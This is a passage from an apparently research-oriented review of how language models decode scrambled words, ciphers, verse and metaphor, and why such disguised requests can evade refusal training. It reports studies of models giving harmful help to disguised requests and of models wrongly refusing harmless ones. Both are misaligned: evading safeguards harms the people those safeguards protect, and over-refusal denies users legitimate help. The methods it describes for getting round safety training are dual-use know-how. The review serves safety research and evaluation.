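Llama recovered a larger share than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the recovery score alone is a poor guide when comparing different model families. This may be partly because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. When the researchers subtracted the recovered words from the hidden states starting at an early layer, accuracy dropped sharply in all three models. Subtracting them only in the late layers made little difference, apparently because the models had already used them.

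Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between letters of the same word. Blocking it from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, and blocking it in just the first five layers reduced the number of words recovered. These results agree with the experiments on larger fragments, in which attention gathered the parts of a word early.

Larger models in the same family were better at this. With single letters, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points on ARC-Easy, the 3-billion version 6.7 and the 7-billion version 2.3. Gemma-2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion. Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points, so factors other than size also mattered. Long tokens were usually harder to recover than short ones. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but 39% of those with five or more letters.

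In these tests and in the *Word Factory* experiments, the letters always stayed in order. The results explain how a model can put a word back together from unusual pieces, but not how it can do so when the pieces are also in the wrong order or contain the wrong letters, as happens when a word is scrambled.

### Word form and context

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tested how shuffling a word's inner letters affects language models. They chose words of at least ten letters that enter the model as single tokens. They kept the first and last letters in place and shuffled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the letters between them. With half of them shuffled, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also replaced none, some or all of the other words in the passage with underscores. Including the normal spelling, this gave 25 combinations of scrambling and context,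 which they ran on 7,556 text samples with three Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

To measure recovery, they compared the hidden state x of the original word with the hidden state y of the last fragment of the scrambled one, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value of 0 means they have nothing in common by this measure. The researchers found that the score had some connection with behaviour, because when scrambling lowered the similarity, the model's predictions for the following text generally moved further from those for the normal spelling.

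In the first layer, the representation of a scrambled word had no resemblance to that of the original, however mild the scrambling. The similarity rose through the network, and by the last layer it was close to 1 for words with a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, but only about 0.5 for words with all of them shuffled. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model may end up treating such a string as an unrelated word instead of matching it to the original.

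Removing some or all of the context hardly changed these scores, even when every inner letter was shuffled. The researchers also found that particular attention heads, small units within a layer's attention, concentrated on the fragments of the scrambled word. More of these heads became active as the scrambling increased, but the models did not switch to using the context. People seem to be more flexible, relying more on context when a word's form doesn't give them enough information.

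At first sight this contradicts Sperduti and Moreo, who found context to be very informative. The two results fit together if one treats recovery as a problem of probability. Let w be a word the sender might have meant, s the string as typed and c the context. If the way people scramble a word doesn't depend on the context, then

P(w | s, c) ∝ P(s | w) × P(w | c)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the chance that someone who means w would type s, and the second is the chance of w in that context. Hardly any two words of ten letters or more have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters, so the first factor is usually enough to identify a long word. In a scrambled text, the first factor is about the same for "form" and "from", so only the second can distinguish them.

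Llama models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a word can draw only on what came before it, whereas BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank. On average, half of the context that Wang and colleagues removed came after the scrambled word, so it could not have affected their score. Their finding is good evidence that these Llama models can recover long, lightly scrambled words without help from the sentence, but weaker evidence about short words or about what a model can work out after it has processed the whole message.

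The formula also shows why "listen" is a better disguise for "silent" than "slient" is. Nearly everyone who types "listen" means "listen". If, say, one person in 100,000 who means "silent" types "listen" without warning, "silent" would have to be about 100,000 times as likely as "listen" from context alone for the two readings to be equally likely. Announcing that the word is an anagram rules out "listen", because nobody who meant "listen" would type it as its own anagram. The remaining candidates are "silent", "enlist", "tinsel" and "inlets".

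### Solving an anagram in writing

An anagram of this kind calls for a different procedure, which people use for crossword clues. The solver writes down the letters, thinks of a word, and checks whether the letters match. A language model can do the same in its reply or in working that it writes before the reply. For "tnelis" the steps might be:

1. Write out the letters: t, n, e, l, i, s.
2. Propose a word, such as "tinsel".
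3. Spell the proposed word and cross off its letters against the list.
4. If the letters match, check whether the word makes sense in the message. If they don't, or if it doesn't, propose another word.

Silent recovery depends on the fragments resembling the intended word, and a full anagram may leave very little resemblance. Its first and last letters have moved, and its tokens may have nothing in common with the word. If the anagram is itself a common word, its hidden state fits that word's ordinary meaning. Most of the hidden-state experiments kept the letters in order or left the first and last in place, so they provide little direct evidence about full anagrams. But the BERT model trained on fully sorted words never caught up, which suggests that the ends of a word carry useful information.

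Writing also allows more steps. Each time a model produces a token, it passes the text through a fixed number of layers, which leaves limited room to try a word, reject it and try another. Once it has written down the letters and the first failed candidate, it can use both in the next step, much as a person solving an anagram uses a sheet of paper.

Step 4 is impossible without context. "Silent", "listen", "enlist", "tinsel" and "inlets" all pass the letter check for "tnelis", so a solver can't tell which one the sender meant. Long words are harder to find, but a match is easier to confirm because they have fewer common anagrams. "Encyclopedia" has none, so a model that finds a matching word can be fairly sure of it.

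A model that can run code can avoid most of the difficulty by using a short program to find every dictionary word with exactly the same letters as the scrambled one. It then only has to choose among them.

### How well models handle letters

Without code, steps 1 and 3 depend on working with the individual letters of a word, which language models have been surprisingly bad at. The model receives a single token such as "listen" as one item, so it must have already learned the spelling.

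Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, measured how accurately four models of roughly seven billion parameters spell out tokens letter by letter. They gave each model three examples, such as "hello" followed by h e l l o, and then a token to spell. The tokens had at least five letters, and an answer counted as correct only if every letter was right. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. The tokens came from each model's own vocabulary, so the scores are not strictly comparable. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and became less accurate further into the token.

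The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict each letter of a token from its embedding, before any layer had processed it. For the three models with large vocabularies, these classifiers found the first letter more than 80% of the time but did progressively worse on later letters. In the hidden states, the later letters became reliably detectable only after a sharp rise in accuracy further up the network, a little under halfway through in LLaMA3-8B. Models therefore seem to work out a word's letters later than they assemble a word from fragments, which they mostly finish within the early and middle layers.

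A model that solves an anagram in writing has to spell both words to check "silent" against "listen", which gives it two chances to make a mistake. If the errors were independent, LLaMA3-8B would spell both words correctly about 89% of the time (0.9441²) and Amber about 35% (0.5886²), even after thinking of the right word. A misspelling can make the model reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

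In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested models' letter skills on a larger scale, with questions built from 175,000 strings of four to ten letters. The questions asked how often a letter occurs in a word, how many different letters the word has, or where a given letter first or last appears. Seven models averaged 50.33%, ranging from 34.72% for Mistral-7B to 70.73% for GPT-4o.

Counting a letter was the easiest task, with an average accuracy of 77.34%, and finding its last position was the hardest, at 32.37%. Accuracy fell as words got longer, but the number of tokens in a word made almost no difference to finding a letter's first position. The length of the token containing that letter mattered more, with a modest average correlation of −0.23. This suggests that letters can be harder to locate in a familiar word that is one long token than in a misspelling split into several short ones,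 which would be another difference between "listen" and "slient".

*CharBench* measures separate skills and contains no anagrams. A model that scores low on letter positions could still solve anagrams fairly well by remembering common ones, and a model that scores high could fail to think of the right word. Uzan and Pinter also note that telling a model to spell the word first, or giving it a code interpreter, can partly make up for the weakness.

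All seven models in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier, so its average may not describe current systems. None of these studies of hidden states or letter skills includes a frontier model from 2026, and there appear to be no published anagram scores for one. Researchers best understand the internal processes of small, open models that are several generations behind the assistants most people use.

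In 2023 Cao and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, could restore heavily scrambled text almost perfectly. As Wang and colleagues point out, Cao's team compared only the model's input with its output, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 recovered the words silently or needed to write them down. Because a leading model could already do the task more than three years ago, an operator who wants a cautious estimate should assume that a current frontier model will recover a lightly scrambled word nearly every time. For a disguise like "listen", the estimate depends mainly on whether the message gives the model a reason to look for an anagram.

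## Why understanding a request does not always lead to refusing it

Once a model has read "slient" as "silent", the next question is whether it refuses. One might expect it to refuse a disguised request as often as the plainly worded version, since the two have the same meaning. An argument against this has three premises:

1. The model recovers the meaning of the disguised request.
2. Its refusal depends partly on particular words being present, and the disguise has removed them.
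3. Its safety training contained mostly plain wording, so it had little chance to learn to refuse disguised requests.

If all three are true, a model can understand a request that it would normally refuse and still answer it. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, a term from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises the idea. A model learns language and reasoning from a vast amount of data, and these abilities carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Safety training uses much less data, and the model tends to fit its patterns too closely. The model may therefore understand requests in a form that it has not learned to refuse.

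Wei and colleagues described a second kind of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt triggers the model's training to be helpful so strongly that its safety training has less effect. A word puzzle could cause either failure, or both.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The word recovery experiments support the first premise for single, lightly scrambled words. To refuse for the right reason, a model must also recognise that the whole request is harmful, and it can recognise this without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's message with those after the few marker tokens that the chat format adds to the end of it.

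At the end of the message, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. After the markers that follow the message, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The difference was clearest when the model made a mistake. Harmful requests that it answered resembled other harmful requests at the first position and ordinary harmless ones at the second. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern.

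The researchers then computed a direction for each signal by subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's. Adding such a direction to a hidden state while the model runs is called steering. They asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Steering towards harmfulness tended to change the answer from no to yes, but steering towards refusal left it at no. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

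*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar gap. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a simple classifier could already detect the danger from the model's hidden state at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

The harmfulness signal can be harder to find when a request is embedded in other text. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested classifiers that read only the last token of a prompt. They detected at least 96% of the directly worded requests in two collections of harmful prompts, but missed many harmful requests embedded in other text. Making the classifiers more sensitive would have increased their false positives. The signal may have been present at earlier tokens, but a model could also recover every word of a disguised request and still represent its harmfulness only weakly. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it, but they did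 not test scrambled words, so their results do not show how often this happens with anagrams.

### How much a single word matters

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the second premise in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and had another language model label the answers that contained an explicit refusal.

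In one experiment, researchers took 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time and added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. Refusal rates rose in all eight models, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The irrelevant word sometimes triggered a refusal when the harmful content of the request had not.

Another experiment used harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused. Replacing one word that had harmful associations with a synonym that had none lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

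Neither experiment completely separates wording from meaning. Adding a word to the end of a prompt may change what the prompt seems to ask for. When the researchers added especially provocative words to harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. A person might also hesitate over a gardening question that ended with a violent word.

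The synonym test avoids this problem, but synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models check whether each edited prompt still made the same request. One accepted 61% of the substitutions and the other 79%. Among those that both accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone.

Similar substitutions lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, but the share of responses that a guard model rated harmful rose by at most 4 points. Most of the responses that were no longer refusals were therefore not harmful answers. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the drafting model found no synonym without a harmful association.

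### A shared signal for harmful words

Zhang and colleagues also looked for what harmful words have in common inside a model. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each consisting of a harmful word and a neutral one of similar length. For prompt p and word pair w, D is the difference between the hidden states that the two words produce just before the model starts its answer. They divided it into four parts:

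D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

The first part, μ, is the same for every prompt and word pair. A depends only on the prompt, B depends only on the word pair, and I depends on the combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model used to develop the method, μ made up 30% of the total squared size of the differences and B made up 15%. Different harmful words therefore push the hidden state in much the same direction.

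To test whether this direction affects refusal, the researchers subtracted 1.5μ from the hidden states of prompts with an added harmful word, which lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Adding 1.5μ to the hidden states of the original prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. Using 0.75μ instead had similar but smaller effects, while random vectors of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that the signal contributes to refusal rather than just accompanying it.

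They then used the direction to score 71,583 words for Qwen3.5-4B and ranked words separately for each of the other models. When they added words to prompts not used in the scoring, refusal was 32 to 71 points higher with the highest-scoring words than with the lowest. The rankings differed considerably between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. The lowest-scoring words named styles of writing, which fits the results on verse. The researchers' guesses at which words would lower refusal all failed, so a developer would have to measure these effects.

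A scrambled word might still produce the shared refusal signal, because the signal forms late. In Qwen3.5-4B, it formed at the end of the prompt, mostly in the feed-forward networks of the later layers, and the hidden state at the harmful word itself barely predicted refusal. Models usually finish recovering a scrambled word in the early and middle layers, so the recovered word could be available before the signal forms.

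No published work appears to measure how much of μ a scrambled word produces. If "slient" produced as much of μ as "silent", scrambling would not weaken the cue, and the second premise would give no reason to expect fewer refusals. The argument would be considerably stronger if a model recovered the scrambled word well enough to answer questions about it but produced much less of μ.

### Missed harms and needless refusals

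A model that relies on particular words also refuses harmless requests. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) cites the test set XSTest for the term "lexical overfitting", which means that a model responds to certain words instead of to the meaning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) describe a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

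Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain how training can produce this mistake. Developers often train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. The training program adjusts the model to lower this total loss:

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Here ℓ is small when the model gives a high probability to the desired reply, and α sets the weight of the harmful examples. The model can lower the loss by using any feature that helps distinguish the two sets, even one unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmful set includes a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The phrases "create a video" and "can you help me" then also occur before a refusal, so the model may learn to associate them with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

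Researchers removed the harmful parts from training requests and kept the rest. Before training, a version of Llama 3 altered to refuse less declined 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training only on harmful requests, it refused all the cleaned ones. When the training also included ordinary harmless examples, it refused 71.4%. Rewording the cleaned requests to be much less like the originals reduced that rate to 45.4%.

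The effect also reached unrelated tasks. After training with about 22,000 general harmless examples alongside the harmful ones, the model refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems. When 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers replaced the general ones, it refused about 1%. However, attacks then succeeded on 8.0% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% with the general examples. A commercial assistant that refused nearly all maths problems would not be released, so the experiment probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary products. The models were also small, and a program identified refusals by looking for set phrases.

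Kim and Kim found that the wording of the training replies matters too. They trained two versions of the same base model, one on replies that gave a standard refusal and then a reason, and the other on replies that gave only the reason. The first version answered 39% of the harmless but dangerous-looking questions in XSTest, and the second answered 71%. On two sets of harmful questions, the first version complied with 2% of each, and the second with 2% and 6%. Kim and Kim think standard refusals encourage the model to rely on superficial cues.

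*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains why a model can both miss attacks and refuse harmless texts. If a word w nearly always appears with attacks in the training data, then P(attack | w) is high, and the model can do well in training by detecting w instead of judging the threat. Like a keyword filter, it then misses attacks without the word and refuses harmless texts that contain it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes one such refusal, in which a single token associated with attacks made a specially trained model reject a harmless prompt that the original model had answered.

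### What the training examples cover

The third premise needs evidence that the range of wording in the training data affects what a model refuses. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provided such evidence for grammar in *Mood Matters*. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms without intentionally changing what each one asked for. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten answers was harmful.

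The most successful form had an attack success rate 15 to 71 points higher than that of the commands, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more robust. In three of the eight model families, the increase was greater for the larger model.

Klerings and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful commands from a model's hidden states. It was right about 70% of the time on new commands and about as often on the other forms. They conclude that the models' ability to recognise harm remained largely intact. The accuracy was stable, but half the requests were harmless, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model recognised the harm in any particular request.

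The same researchers examined three public datasets that developers use to train models after their initial training on general text. Commands made up between 59% and 87% of the user requests they classified, depending on the dataset and training stage. To find out whether this imbalance affects refusal, they trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with safety examples that were all commands, and another with safety examples in varied forms. The form that worked best against the first copy had an attack success rate of 85%, compared with 8% against the second. Ordinary commands had a success rate of 0% against the first copy and 23% against the second, perhaps because the second had seen fewer safety examples of that kind.

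This is strong evidence that a model can learn to refuse a request in one form without learning to refuse it in another. The researchers measured grammar, though, so it does not show that the same happens with spelling. There appears to be no published count of scrambled words in safety training data, and the leading AI companies don't publish their full training data. They could add examples of any disguise that becomes well known, so the third premise may be true of a model when an attack first appears but not of its successor.

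In a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, strengthening an internal feature associated with commands made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered in other grammatical forms. It then also refused about half to two-thirds of the similar but harmless requests it had answered before. Weakening the feature produced harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands. This model's refusals therefore depended on both harmfulness and grammar.

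### What a success rate for word puzzles leaves open

A 2025 preprint reported high attack success rates for word puzzles on models of that time. This would be expected if all three premises were true, but a success rate alone cannot show which of them explains the harmful answers. A low rate also does not show that a model is safe, because the model may have failed to solve the puzzle.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* by measuring recovery and harmful help separately. They gave six models the same 105 harmful tasks in several disguises. A task counted as recovered only if the reply identified it and treated it as the task to answer or refuse. A reply that only translated or analysed the text did not count. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Toki Pona is an invented language with a very small vocabulary, so it leaves many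 details of a request unstated.

| Form of the request | Task recovered | Harmful help | Harmful help as a share of recovered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Toki Pona | 15.2% | 2.9% | about 19% |
| Simple letter cipher | 96.2% | 2.9% | about 3% |
| Another disguise | 94.3% | 52.4% | about 56% |

The last column estimates how often the model gives harmful help when it has understood the request. It is the harmful-help rate divided by the recovery rate, on the assumption that every harmful answer came from a task the model had recovered. Toki Pona and the cipher have the same attack success rate, but GPT-4o usually failed to recover the tasks in Toki Pona. It recovered nearly all the tasks in the cipher and gave harmful help with very few of them.

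The cipher is the disguise most like an anagram because it also changes the letters of words. Two newer models gave similar results. Gemini 3 Flash recovered every task in the cipher and gave harmful help with 1.9% of them, while Qwen3-Max recovered 99% and gave no harmful help. Hiding the usual words is therefore not enough to prevent a refusal. The last row shows that a model can also recover tasks and often give harmful help, so the result for one disguise poorly predicts the result for another.

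When Jiang and colleagues translated the Toki Pona requests into English and made them progressively more explicit, all six models recovered the meaning more often, with increases of 15 to 41 points, but harmful help did not consistently rise or fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave only blocked or empty replies to the cipher requests, so we can't tell from these replies whether the models themselves would have understood or refused them.

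An attack success rate is also a poor measure of how useful the answers were. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeatedly sent harmful requests without disguising them. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. A high success rate for a puzzle is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also test the plain request with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

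The judge's mistakes can also differ between systems, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. If a is the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly labels harmful, then the expected result is

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

If 10% of answers are harmful, a judge that detects 90% of them and mislabels 20% of the harmless ones will label 27% of all answers harmful. Word puzzles could increase the share of harmless answers that are mislabeled, since a reply that only solves the puzzle may contain an alarming word without giving harmful help.

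Even an accurate result from 2025 would describe models that developers have since replaced, and both word recovery and refusal may have changed.

### Other explanations and how to test them

The word-level study's findings may not hold for current assistants, because Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 27 billion parameters and turned off the thinking mode in which some models write out their reasoning before answering. Klerings and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, and their results suggest that size alone does not solve the problem. Their results provide less evidence about the effect of thinking, which gives a model a chance to consider the request before it starts to reply.

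Thinking before it replies could also restore the missing word. If a model solves an anagram by writing out the answer, the normal spelling becomes part of the text it is processing and may trigger a refusal, just as it would in a plain request. The timing probably matters, since earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues shows that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. The word may therefore come too late if it first appears halfway through a helpful answer, but not if the model writes it while thinking. The quiz assistant can give away the answer even while refusing, as in "The letters spell silent, but I can't confirm that."

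A demanding puzzle might also distract the model. It may treat solving the puzzle as its main task and give less weight to whether it should answer the request inside. This explanation could be true even if refusal does not depend on particular words, and it is closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation. No published experiment appears to compare it directly with the missing-word explanation.

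Researchers could make the comparison without harmful material. They could train a small open model to decline questions about lighthouses, using only plainly worded examples, and then test it on new questions. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Test | If the missing word is the cause | If distraction is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about lighthouses | mostly refuses | mostly refuses |
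| "Lighthouse" as an anagram, with an immediate answer | often answers | often answers |
| The same anagram, with the solved word written out first | mostly refuses | often answers |
| Plain question combined with an unrelated anagram | mostly refuses | often answers |

In a separate chat, the researchers would ask the model what each disguised question was about, and leave out any whose topic it could not identify. Otherwise they might mistake a failure to solve the anagram for a failure to refuse. They would also need a version of the third test in which the model writes out an unrelated word, in case the extra writing alone makes a refusal more likely.

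To test the third premise, researchers could train a second copy of the model with some scrambled questions among its examples, then test both copies on questions scrambled in new ways. If only the second copy refused, the range of training examples would probably explain the difference.

A model trained to avoid lighthouses may behave differently from a commercial assistant, but researchers can test the second premise on an assistant too. They could take harmless questions that it wrongly refuses, such as one about choking an opponent in judo, and lightly scramble the alarming word. If the assistant still identified the question correctly but refused it less often, the word's normal spelling must have contributed to the refusal. Running the test with thinking on and off would show whether the difference disappears when the assistant writes out the word before answering.

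## Poetry and other indirect wording

With indirect wording, the sender replaces the revealing word with metaphor, verse or story instead of scrambling it. For example, the quiz player could ask, "Is the answer what a bell is until someone strikes it?"

Unlike an anagram, this riddle gives the model no letters to check "silent" against, and "quiet", "still" and "motionless" also describe an unstruck bell. The player could add that the word has six letters, which would rule out those three. A longer request in metaphor is easier to misread, because the model has to infer what each image stands for and how much detail the sender wants. It may write a fluent answer to a different question from the one the sender meant.

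Letter-based filters miss the riddle because it contains no form of "silent". A filter that measures how unusual a text's characters are would also miss it, because the riddle is written in normal English. Blocking all metaphor and verse would turn away far more songwriters and students than cheats, because people use indirect wording all the time. For example, "It's freezing in here" is often a request to close a window.

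Verse and indirect wording often occur together, but they are different. A rhyming recipe can name every ingredient, and a metaphor can appear in plain prose. Researchers who compare verse with prose usually change several features at once, including line breaks, amount of metaphor, vocabulary and length. Any of these could affect whether a model refuses.

### Verse and prose on one model

In November 2025, researchers at Icaro Lab, part of the Italian company DexAI, reported that requests in verse drew more unsafe answers than requests in prose across 25 models. Federico Pierucci, one of the authors, told the German broadcaster DW that the group was still trying to find out whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor was responsible (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025).

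Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, looked for the cause in Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. They took 1,197 harmful requests in prose from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, produce a matching set of 1,200 in verse. Qwen answered all of them with its thinking mode turned off. Three judge models labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and people then checked the labels.

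| Form of the request | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1,072 | 125 | 10.44% |
| Verse | 637 | 563 | 46.92% |

Chance cannot explain a gap of this size. The 95% intervals for the rate of unsafe answers are about 9% to 12% for prose and 44% to 50% for verse. Each request was posed in both prose and verse, so the totals imply that at least 435 requests drew an unsafe answer only in verse. Qwen still answered more than half of the verse requests safely.

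A smaller set in the same study gave a different result. People labelled the answers to 20 pairs of requests and found seven unsafe answers to verse and six to prose. With so few pairs, this doesn't contradict the main result, since the 95% interval for seven out of 20 runs from 18% to 57%. The high number for prose is more surprising. If the true rate were 10.44%, as in the main set, six or more unsafe answers out of 20 would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The small set covered four areas of severe risk, including cyberattacks and manipulation, so Qwen may have refused those requests less reliably in any form. The human labellers may also have been stricter than the judge models.

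The main comparison has other weaknesses. The verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones, and a longer prompt might weaken refusal even if it contained no poetry. Ruling this out would require prose prompts of the same length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse and was also one of the three judges. If it made some requests more explicit or detailed while rewriting them, the verse and prose versions would no longer be quite the same request. The rates therefore measure the combined effect of everything that changed.

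### Removing one poetic device at a time

To separate these effects, Sorokoletova and colleagues used ablation, which means removing one component and checking whether the result changes. They divided poetic devices into three levels. One covered sounds, word choice and sentence structure, another covered rhyme, metre and stanza form, and the last covered imagery. They removed each device from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and also added it to prose that Qwen had refused, using 30 pairs for each test.

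A single device changed the outcome about 16% of the time on average, in either direction. For example, removing the rhyme scheme moved five of the 30 poems towards refusal. Adding rhyme to the prose made seven of the 30 answers unsafe, but the researchers concluded that the rhyme itself caused none of them, because making the text rhyme had forced them to replace explicit words with milder ones.

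They then swapped words between the two forms. Moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems changed Qwen's behaviour, but exchanging fairly neutral terms did not. In one example, adding or removing purely figurative language also made no difference. The researchers conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient to produce unsafe answers. They think these answers come from an accumulation of unusual features, combined with the loss of the explicit words that safety training has taught the model to detect.

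The claim that no device is necessary holds for rhyme, since 25 of the 30 poems still drew unsafe answers without it. The size of each effect is much less certain. Removing rhyme changed five of 30 outcomes, or 17%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 34%. For seven out of 30, the interval is about 12% to 41%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the devices. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a device that changes 10% of outcomes from one that changes 20% would take about 200 poems per device.

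Small effects could plausibly add up, at least arithmetically. If each of five devices independently changed 16% of outcomes, removing all five would change 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. But the devices are not independent because, as the researchers point out, removing the rhyme also alters the sounds, sentence structure, rhythm and word choice. The researchers also tested some combinations, but they give no rate for these to compare with the 16%. They support accumulation mainly with worked examples in which Qwen refused only after nearly all the devices had been removed.

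The study also needs a better estimate of how often rewriting alone changes the outcome. If a model was close to refusing, a small edit can change its response whichever device the edit removes. If rewording a poem while keeping its rhyme changed the outcome in four cases out of 30, the five cases after removing rhyme would be very weak evidence that rhyme matters. Exchanging neutral terms partly controls for this when testing vocabulary, but not when testing rhyme or metre.

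Results from Zhang and colleagues support the finding about vocabulary, because replacing single words lowered refusal rates. But those replacements raised the share of harmful answers by at most 4 points, while verse raised it by 36. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and judges, and verse can replace many words at once. Still, they suggest that missing vocabulary is only part of the explanation.

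A cleaner experiment would vary the form and the wording separately. With a model trained to decline questions about lighthouses, researchers could write each question in four versions of equal length:

| | Names the lighthouse | Describes it without naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | A | B |
| Verse | C | D |

The difference in answer rate between A and B would show the effect of leaving the word out, and the difference between A and C would show the effect of verse. If the two effects add up, D's rate should exceed A's by their sum. A larger gap would be evidence that verse and indirect wording reinforce each other, which the 30-pair tests could not establish. As with the anagrams, the researchers would have to exclude any question whose subject the model could not identify.

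### What the model attends to

Sorokoletova and colleagues also considered whether Qwen fails to notice that it is reading a poem. To find out, they examined its attention weights. Every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, and a larger weight means that the head draws more on that token. The researchers recorded these weights while Qwen wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer and reduced them to a short list of numbers:

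1. At every layer and every step, keep only the largest weight that any of the 40 heads gives to each token of the prompt.
2. Divide the 50 steps into an early, a middle and a late phase.
3. Divide the 40 layers into four groups that behave similarly. The last of these contains 33 layers.
4. Label the prompt's tokens as figurative language, harmful instruction, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", or punctuation. A token can have more than one label.
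5. Average the weights for each combination of phase, layer group and label.

In symbols, for phase p, layer group c and label g,

f(p, c, g) = average of maxₕ A(h, t, l, i)

where A(h, t, l, i) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i at step t, and the average covers all the steps in p, layers in c and tokens in g. This gives 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers per prompt, whatever its length.

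The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to make predictions from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one of two answers based on the total. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt was verse or prose | 98.5% | 50% |
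| Whether the answer to a prose prompt was unsafe | 67.3% | 50% |
| Whether the answer to a verse prompt was unsafe | 65.8% | 53% |

More flexible classifiers did about equally well. The researchers infer that the model reliably distinguishes verse from prose, but that this has little to do with whether it refuses. They attribute the problem to how the model detects harm in an unusual style.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because verse and prose differ in obvious ways. Line breaks count as punctuation in this scheme, and poems have many of them. Length could also distinguish the two. If function words receive the same share of the attention in a short prompt and in one 3.3 times as long, each word in the longer prompt gets only about 30% as much on average. The features that pointed most strongly to prose were those for function words and punctuation, as one would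 expect if the probe were partly measuring length. Averaging prevents a large group of tokens from having a high total merely because it is large, but it doesn't correct for the length of the prompt. A probe trained on verse and prose of equal length would be a much better test.

The weak prediction of unsafe answers is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. The researchers recorded the attention weights while Qwen was writing its answer. Anyone reading the same 50 tokens could often tell whether it was refusing, so the 72 averages apparently lost much of the information needed for the prediction. Keeping only the largest weight discards those of the other 39 heads, and the group of 33 layers combines most of the network into one average. Other studies have found clear signals of harm and refusal in hidden states, and the researchers think the relevant computation probably involves the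 feed-forward networks too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well Qwen recognised the harm in a poem.

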